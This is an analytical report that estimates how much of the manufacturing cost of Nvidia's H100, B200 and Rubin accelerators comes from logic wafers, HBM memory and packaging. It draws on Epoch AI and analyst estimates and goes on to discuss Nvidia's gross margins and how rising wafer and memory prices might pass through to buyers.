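# How much of an AI accelerator's cost is the wafer, and what that says about Nvidia's margins and the price of compute

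## The parts of an AI accelerator and how their cost is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its accelerators and pays other firms to make them. It introduced the H100 in 2022 and announced the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in 2024. The H100 and B200 both have logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in a package that holds them together and carries signals between them.

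TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, dozens at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Somala, in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, estimates that the logic dies account for less than 15% of the cost of making a B200.

That share matters for the price of AI compute because, if wafers are about a seventh of the cost of making an accelerator, higher wafer prices alone can't make it much more expensive to produce. TSMC may still be unable to make enough wafers, even though they are a small part of the cost.

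Nvidia and its suppliers keep most of their contract prices private, so outsiders estimate an accelerator's cost part by part. Their results depend on what they count as a part and where they count the cost of failures.

### From wafer to module

According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company buys wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

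TSMC makes the logic dies for both the H100 and the B200. The H100 uses TSMC's 4N process, and the B200 uses a close relative, 4NP. Despite the 4 in their names, both processes belong to TSMC's 5 nm family, a generation of manufacturing technology known as a process node. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a dataset on the components of AI chips, estimates that testing a finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks.

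The die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and the cost of the dies that don't is spread over those that do. A working die can still have defects. The H100's die has 144 identical processing blocks, but the specifications from NVIDIA (2022) show only 132 of them switched on in the main server version and 114 in the version for a standard expansion slot. This is probably so that dies with a few dead blocks can still be sold. If so, a yield of 60% means that 60% of dies are good enough to sell, and the share of perfect ones is lower.

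HBM is DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, stacked in layers. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the typical stack at the time as eight layers of memory on top of a base die that acts as a controller, with connections running vertically through the silicon. Each stack exchanges data over 1,024 parallel lines, sixteen times as many as a DDR5 memory module has. AI models move so much data in and out of memory that an accelerator with slower memory would spend much of its time waiting.

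The logic dies and HBM stacks need many short connections between them, packed closer together than a circuit board allows. TSMC makes these connections with CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the assembly to the circuit board.

When a package fails its test, nobody can recover the dies and memory inside it, so Epoch AI's B200 cost model divides the cost of the dies and memory by the packaging yield, the fraction of assembled packages that work. At a packaging yield of 80%, the cost of each working package includes 1.25 sets of dies and memory.

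Workers mount the circuit board and power-delivery parts last, once the package has passed testing, so a bad package doesn't waste them. The process from the start of CoWoS to the end of final testing takes about eight weeks in Epoch's timetable and produces an accelerator module.

Epoch's figure for manufacturing cost covers that module but not research, software, networking or the data center. It measures what Nvidia pays, so it includes TSMC's profit on the wafer and SK Hynix's or Micron's profit on the memory.

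### The H100 and the B200

The H100 specifications in the table come from Nvidia. Most of the B200 specifications come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a conference presentation by two Nvidia engineers. The memory figure comes from Epoch's cost model.

| | H100 (main server version) | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | one, 814 mm² | two, about 800 mm² each |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion |
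| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP |
| Memory | 80 GB of HBM3 in five stacks | 192 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |

The B200 has two dies because a single die could not be much larger than the H100's. The machines that print chip patterns generally can't expose an area larger than 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², and the H100's die nearly fills it. A new generation would normally move to a finer process node and fit more transistors into the same area. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* attributes the doubling of silicon to trouble with TSMC's first 3 nm process, which kept Nvidia on the same node. A link that carries 10 terabytes a second joins the two dies, and Nvidia treats the pair as a single processor.

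The B200's additional silicon also required a different package. The H100 sits on a single silicon interposer, in a package called CoWoS-S. The interposer is only about 100 microns thick, and larger ones are more likely to crack or peel during manufacture. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, which replaces most of the silicon interposer with an organic layer and keeps small silicon bridges for the densest connections. CoWoS-L is newer and harder to manufacture. Epoch assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages work, and 65–95% of the B200's. Blackwell's packaging yield was low early in production and has since improved.

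The H100 has six places for memory but only five working stacks of 16 GB each, and a piece of blank silicon can fill the sixth place for structural support. For the B200, the cost model uses 192 GB, but NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 180 GB per processor. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* calls the 180 GB "usable", which suggests that the other 12 GB is physically present but unavailable to the customer. If that is right, 192 GB is the correct number for a cost estimate, since Nvidia has to buy all of it.

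### What a good die costs

Dies are rectangles and wafers are circles, so some of every wafer goes to waste. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by 800 mm² gives 88.4 dies. That is too many, because dies that hang over the edge are useless. The formula allows for them by subtracting the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which comes to 23.6. The answer is about 65 dies.

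Epoch estimates the price of a 4NP wafer at $17,000 and the die yield at 40% to 70%, most likely 60%. The results in the table were calculated for this report by applying the formula to those inputs, and are not Epoch's own figures.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost of one good die | Cost of a B200's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 | about $655 | about $1,310 |
| 60% | 39 | about $440 | about $875 |
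| 70% | 45 | about $375 | about $750 |

Somala, who works at Epoch, gives $900 for the pair. The small gap is expected because Epoch's yield range extends further below 60% than above it. The range averages just under 57%, and at that yield the same calculation gives about $925.

An H100 needs only one die, which measures 814 mm². About 63 of these dies fit on a wafer, so at the same wafer price and a 60% yield, each good die costs about $450.

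Yield matters as much as the price of the wafer, so an estimate of a die's cost needs both. A drop in yield from 60% to 40% raises the cost of a die by half, as would a rise in the wafer price from $17,000 to $25,500. In practice, yield is the more uncertain of the two. Across Epoch's range of $16,000 to $19,000 for a 5 nm wafer, the cost of a B200's two dies varies by about $150 at a 60% yield. A fall in yield from 70% to 40% raises it by about $560.

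Smaller corrections would also change the estimate. Epoch AI assumes in its components dataset that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which cuts the count to about 62 dies and raises the cost of the pair to about $920. Tirumala and Wong say only that the B200's silicon totals more than 1,600 mm², so each die could be somewhat larger than 800 mm². Even at the 858 mm² limit, the pair would cost about $950. A higher yield would lower the cost. Epoch's dataset uses yields of 50–85% for advanced dies, with large dies towards the bottom of that range. If the B200's dies reached 85%, which is unlikely given their size, the pair would cost about $620.

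### What the wafer share is a share of

Nearly all the expensive parts of an accelerator start on a wafer, but the wafer share counts only the logic wafer. It is the cost of the logic wafer that goes into an accelerator, divided by the accelerator's manufacturing cost. This leaves out the wafers that memory makers cut into DRAM dies and the 300 mm wafers on which TSMC carries out CoWoS packaging. Epoch's dataset lists the packaging wafers at $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. The CoWoS-L price is the same as Epoch's figure for a logic wafer, so the two are easy to confuse.

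For a B200, that means $875 for the two dies out of about $6,400, or 14%. But the same $875 is between 2% and 3% of the $30,000 to $40,000 selling prices that Somala cites.

The wafer's share is even smaller for a whole server. SemiAnalysis' *AI Server Cost Analysis* puts the price of a DGX H100, Nvidia's own server with eight H100s, at around $270,000. Eight dies at $450 each are $3,600, or 1.3% of that. A data center also includes buildings, cooling, power supply and networks, so logic wafers must be a smaller fraction of its cost. All of these percentages are correct, but they mean little unless the denominator is stated.

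Cost shares can also be calculated across many products. Epoch AI added up component spending on the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and found that logic dies stayed at 13–14% of the total from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. The logic share is consistent with the 14% estimated for the B200, but the two figures are only partly independent, because Epoch AI estimated both and made similar assumptions about wafer prices.

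The two figures also treat failed packages differently. Somala lists packaging losses separately from the $900 for the dies, while Epoch's dataset counts the dies lost in packaging as part of the logic cost. With a packaging yield of 80%, moving those lost dies into the logic line would raise the cost of the B200's two dies from $875 to about $1,090, and the wafer share from 14% to 17%. The total cost would stay the same, so a difference of three percentage points between two estimates may only reflect where they count the lost dies.

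Gross margin and markup are two common measures of the gap between cost and price. Gross margin is price minus cost of goods, divided by price, and cannot exceed 100%. Markup is the same difference divided by cost, and has no upper limit. A product that costs $20 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 80% and a markup of 400%. If the cost falls to $10 and the price stays the same, the gross margin rises to 90% and the markup to 900%.

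Companies' reported gross margins reflect more than the cost of manufacturing a module. Nvidia counts wafers, memory, packaging, boards and testing, but also warranty provisions, write-downs of excess inventory, tariffs and shipping. At the same selling price, a margin based on Epoch's $6,400 estimate will therefore be higher than one based on Nvidia's full costs, even if every component cost in the estimate is correct.

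## Published estimates of what an H100 and a B200 cost to make

The best-known estimate of what an H100 costs to make is $3,320, from the investment bank Raymond James in 2023. Tae Kim, a writer at Barron's, made it public in a social media post. Raymond James has not published its method. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* says the figure covers the chip and the other components on its board, but cautions that it's unclear how deep the analysis goes. The headline's "nearly 1,000%" is too high, since a cost of $3,320 and the article's selling price of $25,000 to $30,000 give a markup of about 650% to 800%.

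The 2024 Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* gave manufacturing costs of about $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200, and attributed both to a Raymond James analyst. These figures also came through social media. The H100 figure may be lower than the earlier $3,320 estimate because component prices dropped or because the analyst rounded differently. Nvidia had only recently announced the B200, so the $6,000 figure must rest partly on forecasts of how well its new packaging would work.

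Neither report breaks its estimate into parts, but the die costs in the previous section give a rough wafer share. A $450 die is about 14% of the H100's estimated $3,320 cost, and a $900 pair is 15% of the B200's estimated $6,000.

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made almost $190,000 of gross profit on each $270,000 DGX H100 server. That leaves a little over $80,000 of cost, or about $10,000 for each of the eight H100s and its share of the processors, switches, ordinary memory and other parts. At Raymond James' estimate of $3,320 each, the H100s would make up about a third of the server's cost. That is plausible, but a cost of $2,000 or $5,000 per H100 would be too, so the server estimate is a weak test of Raymond James' figure.

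In March 2024, SemiAnalysis estimated the H100's gross margin at above 85%, meaning the accelerator costs less than 15% of its price to make. A cost of $3,320 fits that estimate at any price above about $22,100. SemiAnalysis has also broken down the cost of the H100 baseboard into dies, HBM, CoWoS, yield losses, power delivery and other items, but the breakdown is available only to paying subscribers.

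For its report *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the market research firm Yole Group took an H100 apart, X-rayed the package, cut cross-sections through it, and examined the logic die, memory, interposer and filler die. It then reconstructed the manufacturing process and estimated the cost of each stage. A teardown like this can replace guesses about the size of the interposer or the number of memory dies with measurements. It can't reveal the yield, because examining a finished module doesn't show how many others failed, and Yole lists its yields as hypotheses. The cost figures are available only to buyers of the report. Yole's description of the report mentions HBM2e, an older generation of memory than the HBM3 in the main server version, so Yole probably took apart the expansion-card version of the H100.

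### Epoch AI's model of the B200

Epoch AI has published its inputs and calculation along with its result, so outsiders can check each step. Its B200 estimate was online by December 2025.

Epoch AI gave the uncertain inputs ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program picks a random value for each of these inputs, adds up the cost of one B200, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate. The price of memory ranges from $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with values near $15 picked most often, so the 192 GB in a B200 costs between about $2,690 and $3,260.

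Somala reports the central results, which add up to about $6,400:

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's packaging revenue |
| Dies and HBM lost in packaging | about $1,000 | 16% | packaging yield of 65–95% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% | $17,000 wafer, die yield of 40–70% |
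| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% | the remainder |

The packaging figure is the least direct. TSMC and Nvidia don't disclose what a Blackwell package costs, so Epoch AI took TSMC's revenue from all advanced packaging and worked down to a single accelerator. Leaving out one adjustment, the calculation is

packaging cost ≈ R × c × n × m / U

where R is TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, c is the part of it that comes from CoWoS (70–85%), n is Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity (63–70%), and U is the number of Blackwell accelerators (4.5–5.0 million). The multiplier m, between 1.0 and 1.3, turns a share of capacity into a share of revenue. Analysts measure capacity in wafers, and Nvidia probably pays more per wafer than other customers because its packages are large and complicated. The remaining adjustment is for Blackwell Ultra, a later version with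 more memory, whose packaging Epoch assumes costs 25–40% more.

Setting c, n, m and U all to the values that make packaging cheapest gives about half the estimate that the most expensive values give. Random draws rarely combine such extreme values, so the simulated range is narrower.

Epoch AI's later dataset prices packaging by the wafer, which allows a rough check on the $1,100 packaging estimate. Epoch allows 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack, so the B200's eight stacks and two dies cover about 2,570 mm². By the same formula as for dies, about 14 packages fit on a wafer. At $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer, each package costs about $1,210, or about $1,520 if one in five fails. Fewer may fit in practice, since the parts need gaps between them. The $1,100 estimate could therefore be a few hundred dollars too low. Using $1,520 would raise the total to about $6,800 and lower the wafer share from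 14% to 13%.

Packaging losses are the largest source of uncertainty. Somala puts them at $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to packaging yields of about 90% and 69%. The full 65–95% range of yields would produce losses from $200 to more than $2,000, so Somala's range probably leaves out the most extreme draws. *Nvidia B200 Costs $6,400 to Produce, Gross Margin Hits 82%* (2026), an AI-generated gentic.news article about Epoch's work, puts the total cost at $5,700 to $7,300. A range that wide is plausible because packaging losses alone vary by almost $1,300.

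The simulation also can't correct a wrong assumption about HBM prices. Nvidia negotiates these prices privately, and they vary with the volume and length of the contract. If the true price is outside the $14–17 range, the simulation will never sample it.

### Charging lost dies to the wafer

When a package fails, most of the value lost is memory. At a packaging yield of 80%, the losses for each working B200 are $225 of dies and $725 of HBM, which together are close to the $1,000 in Epoch's estimate.

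Counting the lost dies as logic raises the logic cost from $900 to $1,125 and the wafer share to about 18%. The $1,125 figure is better for estimating the effect of a rise in wafer prices, because Nvidia has to buy the lost dies too. A 10% rise would add about $112 to the cost of a B200, compared with $90 if the lost dies were left out.

Memory changes more. With its own losses included, HBM costs about $3,625, or 57% of the total instead of 45%.

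### How the shares changed from 2024 to 2025

The component shares for four chip designers in the previous section come from a dataset that Epoch AI released in May 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI multiplied the cost of the parts in each chip by the number of chips produced each quarter, and used 10,000 random draws to estimate the uncertainty.

Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. The ranges in brackets, from Epoch AI, show a component's share when its own cost is at the low or high end of Epoch's estimate and the other costs stay at their central values.

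| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

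Spending on logic dies more than doubled, but their share of the cost stayed about the same because spending on everything else grew too. The ranges for logic overlap so much that its share could have risen or fallen by a few percentage points.

The increase in memory's share is better supported. Its ranges in the table don't overlap. They do overlap under a harsher test that sets the cost of memory at one extreme and all other costs at the opposite one, which gives 42–62% for early 2024 and 54–73% for late 2025. But this test probably overstates the uncertainty in the change, because an error in Epoch's memory prices would likely shift the share in both quarters in the same direction.

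With packaging losses counted as they are in this dataset, logic makes up 18% of the B200's cost and memory makes up 57%. Logic's share is higher than the late-2025 average, probably because the B300, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerator, lowers that average with its 288 GB of memory. The B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch's B200 inputs give a rough cost for the B300. With the same $900 of dies, 288 GB of memory at $15 per gigabyte, an 80% packaging yield and the 25–40% premium on packaging, a B300 costs about $8,400 to $8,600 to make. Logic is then 13% of the cost and memory 64%, almost the same as the averages for late 2025. Epoch's two sets of estimates are therefore consistent, although both would be wrong if they share a mistaken price.

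The memory maker Micron put the entire HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of $31.5 billion for the four designers fits within that. Epoch also compared its estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024 with the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. These comparisons support Epoch's figures for production and memory spending, but they don't test its assumed yield for logic dies, which matters most for the wafer share.

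### Estimates for Rubin

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses logic dies made on TSMC's 3 nm process. Each Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of memory, the same as a B300, but Money Today (2026) reports that the move to HBM4, a new generation of memory, has raised the memory's price.

Several of the published figures are selling prices. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies will pay about $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators, including $55,000 for each accelerator. The estimate is labelled a "bill of materials", which normally lists what the maker pays for parts, but PC Gamer points out that these are the buyers' costs and probably include a large markup.

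Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the manufacturing cost of a "Superchip", which combines two Rubin accelerators with one Vera processor, at an estimated $38,902. Memory makes up 62% of that, but most of the memory cost, $19,355, is for the Vera processor's ordinary memory. The 62% is therefore a poor comparison for the B200's memory share, which covers only HBM.

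The article also gives an HBM4 cost of $4,943 per accelerator, but its memory total only adds up if that amount covers both accelerators. The price per gigabyte would be about $17 if the amount covers one accelerator and less than $9 if it covers two. The lower price is hard to believe because Epoch's range for the older HBM3E starts at $14. If $4,943 is the cost for one accelerator, the Superchip total is probably about $5,000 too low.

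TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that the parts for the whole rack cost $2.1 million. At $38,902 each, the rack's 36 Superchips would cost $1.4 million, which leaves $700,000 for networking, cooling, power and the rest. The two totals are compatible, but the article's memory figures are hard to reconcile. It says that memory could reach 29% of the $2.1 million, and also that the processors' memory alone would have cost $1.2 million, which is 57%.

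Memory may soon cost far more than in any of these breakdowns. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the HBM in one Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,300, more than twice the cost of making an entire B200. Even if Rubin's logic dies cost double the B200's $900, they would be only about a tenth of the total, assuming packaging and other parts cost the same as in the B200.

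### Checking the estimates against each other

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, 141 GB instead of 80 GB. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $3,480 to make. According to Yole Group's *NVIDIA GPU H200 Hopper*, Nvidia kept the H100's packaging design, so the H200 should cost about $915 more than the H100, the price of the extra 61 GB of HBM at $15 per gigabyte. But Epoch AI's estimate is only $160 higher than Raymond James' estimate for the H100.

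Taking $915 off Epoch's H200 gives about $2,565 for an H100, which is $755 less than Raymond James' figure. The estimates are about three years apart, so falling prices could explain some of the gap. SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that Nvidia was buying all its HBM3 from a single supplier, so Nvidia may have paid more for memory then. But for memory to explain the whole gap, 80 GB of HBM would have had to cost $1,955, or more than $24 per gigabyte, assuming the rest of an H100 costs the same as the rest of Epoch's H200. Raymond James may also have assumed lower yields or counted more of the board.

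Nvidia's accounts help to choose between these estimates. In April 2025, US export restrictions blocked sales of the H20, an H100-generation chip that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Companies record inventory at cost, not at selling price. Epoch AI cites independent reports that the restrictions affected 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each.

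The H20 launched with 96 GB of memory, 16 GB more than the H100. Adding $240 for the extra memory to the $2,565 estimate gives about $2,800, which is inside the range. Adding it to Raymond James' $3,320 gives $3,560, which is outside the range, and at that cost $1.9 billion would cover only about 530,000 chips. So the lower estimate fits better, at least for chips made around the start of 2025. The check is inexact because some of the inventory may have been unfinished chips or loose parts, and the number of H20s is an estimate.

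The write-down also gives only a total. Two accelerators can cost the same to make and have quite different wafer shares, so the split between logic and memory still depends on estimates of wafer prices and yields. The shares in the table assume a good die costs $450 in the H100, H200 and H20, and the B200's pair of dies costs $900. Except where noted, the shares exclude the cost of dies lost in packaging.

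| Accelerator | Manufacturing cost | Basis | Wafer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3,320 | Raymond James, 2023 | 14% |
| H100 | about $3,100 | Raymond James analyst, 2024 | 15% |
| H100 | about $2,565 | Epoch AI's H200 estimate minus 61 GB of HBM | 18% |
| H20 | $2,700–3,200 | Nvidia's write-down divided by the reported number of chips | 14–17% |
| H200 | $3,480 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 13% |
| B200 | about $6,000 | Raymond James analyst, 2024 | 15% |
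| B200 | about $6,400 | Epoch AI, 2025 | 14%, or 18% with dies lost in packaging |

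## Selling prices, Nvidia's accounts and the effect of dearer wafers

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its accelerators, so outsiders have to estimate the price as well as the cost to work out its margin. Quoted prices for the H100 run from $25,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis' server estimate suggests a price near the lower end. A DGX H100 at $270,000 works out at $33,750 per accelerator, and each H100's share of the other parts costs Nvidia about $6,700. That leaves about $27,000 for the H100 itself, or less if Nvidia makes a profit on the other parts. Resellers asked around $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, but their profit doesn't go to Nvidia.

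The usual price range for Blackwell, $30,000 to $40,000, comes from a March 2024 television interview with Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive at the time. He then qualified it by saying that Nvidia sells whole systems and that prices vary. Nvidia gave no average selling price for its new Vera Rubin systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

The table combines these prices with Raymond James' cost estimate for the H100 and Epoch AI's for the B200.

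| Accelerator | Manufacturing cost | Selling price | Gross margin | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3,320 | $25,000 | 87% | 653% |
| H100 | $3,320 | $30,000 | 89% | 804% |
| H100 | $3,320 | $40,000 | 92% | 1,105% |
| B200 | $6,400 | $30,000 | 79% | 369% |
| B200 | $6,400 | $35,000 | 82% | 447% |
| B200 | $6,400 | $40,000 | 84% | 525% |

If an H100 costs $3,320, the "nearly 1,000%" profit in the 2023 Tom's Hardware headline would need a selling price of about $36,500. The writer may have divided price by cost without first subtracting the cost, since $30,000 is 904% of $3,320. Markup is also very sensitive to the cost estimate. If an H100 costs $2,565, the lower figure derived from Epoch's H200 estimate, the markup at $30,000 is 1,070%, which is higher than the headline figure. The same change in cost raises the gross margin only from 89% to 91%.

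The B200's margin is lower than the H100's because it costs an estimated nearly two times as much to make but doesn't sell for nearly twice as much. Its margin is also less certain than it looks in the table. With a cost of $5,700 to $7,300 and Huang's range of prices, the gross margin could be between 76% and 86%.

### Why Nvidia's reported margin is lower

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about seven percentage points below the 82% margin on a B200 sold at $35,000. Its revenue was $115.8 billion, so its cost of goods was about $29 billion.

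Research spending can't explain the gap, because gross profit is revenue minus only the cost of goods. Nvidia then subtracts operating expenses, which include research. These were $9.2 billion in the quarter, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion.

Gaming chips account for a little of the gap. Their gross margin was 58.46% in the July quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). But Nvidia's Data Center business brings in about 93% of revenue. If the rest of its revenue, about $8.2 billion in the October quarter, earned the gaming margin, the Data Center margin would be about 76%. Most of the gap must therefore be within the Data Center business.

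Nvidia's data center products include much more than accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated a gross margin above 85% for the H100 alone, but its figures for the DGX H100 server imply about 70%. Nvidia buys many of the server's other parts from outside suppliers and probably marks them up much less. If it charged $25,000 for each of the eight H100s, the remaining $70,000 of the server's price would be for parts that cost about $53,000, a gross margin of 24%.

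Parts other than the accelerators make up a larger share of the price of newer systems. Morgan Stanley estimates $55,000 for each of a rack's 72 Rubin accelerators, or about $4 million in total, which is roughly half of the $7.8 million it expects buyers to pay for the rack. The full rack price works out at about $108,000 per accelerator. Nvidia's figures give a similar result. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put the revenue opportunity from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity and said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million accelerators. These figures imply about $113,000 per accelerator, although the $40 billion estimate may include equipment outside the rack.

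If accelerators brought in half of Data Center revenue at a margin of 82%, the other half would need a margin of about 70% to bring the average down to 76%. That is plausible for a mixture of bought-in parts and networking equipment that Nvidia designs itself. Warranty costs and tariffs also lower the margin. Kress said sales of the older H200 to China were lowering it too, but they made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue in the July quarter. Even if Nvidia had sold those chips at cost, they would have lowered the company's margin by at most 0.7 points.

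The rise in memory prices since Epoch's 2025 estimate of $6,400 probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Nvidia's gross margin was even lower a year earlier, at 73.4%.

### What dearer wafers do to the B200's margin

The effect of a wafer price rise depends first on whether Nvidia changes its own price. If Nvidia keeps its price the same, its gross margin falls by the added cost divided by that price. The table assumes a B200 that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000. Including the dies and memory lost in packaging, the logic costs $1,125 and the memory costs $3,625.

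| Change in supplier's price | Added cost | Increase in manufacturing cost | Added cost as share of selling price | New gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 81.7% |
| Wafers up 15% | $169 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 81.2% |
| Wafers doubled | $1,125 | 18% | 3.2% | 78.5% |
| HBM up 15% | $544 | 8.5% | 1.6% | 80.2% |
| HBM doubled | $3,625 | 57% | 10.4% | 71.4% |

Uncertainty about packaging yield makes little difference to the effect of dearer wafers, relative to the selling price. A 15% rise in the wafer price adds about $140 to the cost of each accelerator if the yield is 95%, and about $210 if it is 65%, the two ends of Epoch's range. The higher figure is only 0.6% of the selling price.

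Wafer prices would have to more than triple, from $17,000 to about $52,500, to reduce the B200's margin to 75%. A 65% rise in the price of HBM would have the same effect.

### How much of the increase buyers would pay

A 15% rise in wafer prices adds $169 to Nvidia's cost of making a B200, but the buyer's price could rise by much more. To keep the same percentage margin, Nvidia would have to raise its price in proportion to its cost, which means by 2.6%, or about $920. Each extra dollar of cost would add about $5.50 to the price, so doubling the wafer price would add about $6,150, or 18%. Under this pricing rule, the increase depends on the wafer's share of manufacturing cost, even though wafers account for only about 3% of the buyer's price.

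A seller doesn't necessarily gain by pricing this way. A seller with market power that sets the most profitable price raises it by the same percentage as its cost when a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of sales (constant elasticity). If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the seller passes on only half of the added cost, or about $84 here. A seller that can't make enough for all its customers could already charge the highest price at which it would sell everything. That price depends on demand and the quantity available, so a small increase in cost wouldn't change it.

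Nvidia is short of supply. Kress said in August 2026 that the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, and that customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth. If Nvidia already charges as much as customers will pay, more expensive wafers would come out of its profit. But it may charge less than that to keep customers loyal, in which case it could respond to higher costs by raising prices.

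### Chips that sell closer to cost

Wafer prices matter more when a chip sells for closer to its manufacturing cost. A chip that cost as much to make as Nvidia's B200 would sell for $12,800 at a 50% gross margin. A 15% rise in wafer prices would add $169 to its cost, which is 1.3% of that price, compared with 0.5% of the B200's price.

The effect is even larger for companies that design accelerators for their own use, such as Google with its TPU (tensor processing unit). Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on a TPU, although it still pays for design work and for the profits of its manufacturing and design partners. If Google paid only the manufacturing cost for a chip with the B200's cost breakdown, a 15% rise in wafer prices would increase the chip's cost by 2.6%, and a doubling would increase it by 18%. The cost of running AI models on the chip would rise by less, because Google also pays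 for servers, networks, buildings and electricity.

More expensive wafers would reduce the cost advantage of in-house chips if Nvidia absorbed the increase. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, the price of a B200 would rise by the same percentage as the cost of the in-house chip, and by more in dollars.

Nvidia's gaming chips have a lower margin, 58.46%, so costs take up about 42% of the price, compared with 18% for the B200. The same percentage increase in all costs would therefore reduce the gaming margin by more than twice as many percentage points as the B200's.

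### What happened when memory prices rose

Nvidia's response to a large rise in memory prices in 2026 gives some evidence of how it responds to higher costs. Its gross margin was 75.0% in the July quarter, but in August Kress forecast 74% for the next quarter and 71–72% for the one after that. She expected it to settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028, once Nvidia's own price increases took effect. She blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and named no other component. Memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, she said, and she expected them to rise further.

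The October quarter's gross margin of 74.8% was higher than she had forecast. But in its November outlook, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia still expected a gross margin of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027. If a B200's selling price stayed fixed, doubling wafer prices would lower its margin by about as much as a fall from 74.8% to 71.5%. A rise of about a third in the price of HBM would have a similar effect.

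Besides memory, the switch to Vera Rubin could be lowering the margin, because new products can have low yields at first, as Blackwell's packaging did. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Rubin's first-quarter sales at a little under a fifth of Data Center revenue, and Kress expected its supply to grow. Still, by the end of July Nvidia had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than six times its cost of goods for the July quarter.

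Buyers will pay more as well. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that server builders told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases on systems shipped from early 2027. The size of the increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory. With a gross margin of around 75%, Nvidia could absorb a good deal more of its rising costs, so it seems unwilling rather than unable to do so, although the report takes the increases as a sign that it can't.

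Kress's forecast and the reported price increase give a rough idea of how much of its higher costs Nvidia is passing on to buyers. A system that sells for $100 at a 75% margin costs $25 to make. If the price rises by 15% to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, the middle of her forecast for fiscal 2028, the cost must have risen to about $31.60. The buyer then pays $15 more for a system that costs about $6.60 more to make, and Nvidia's gross profit on it rises from $75 to about $83 despite the lower percentage margin.

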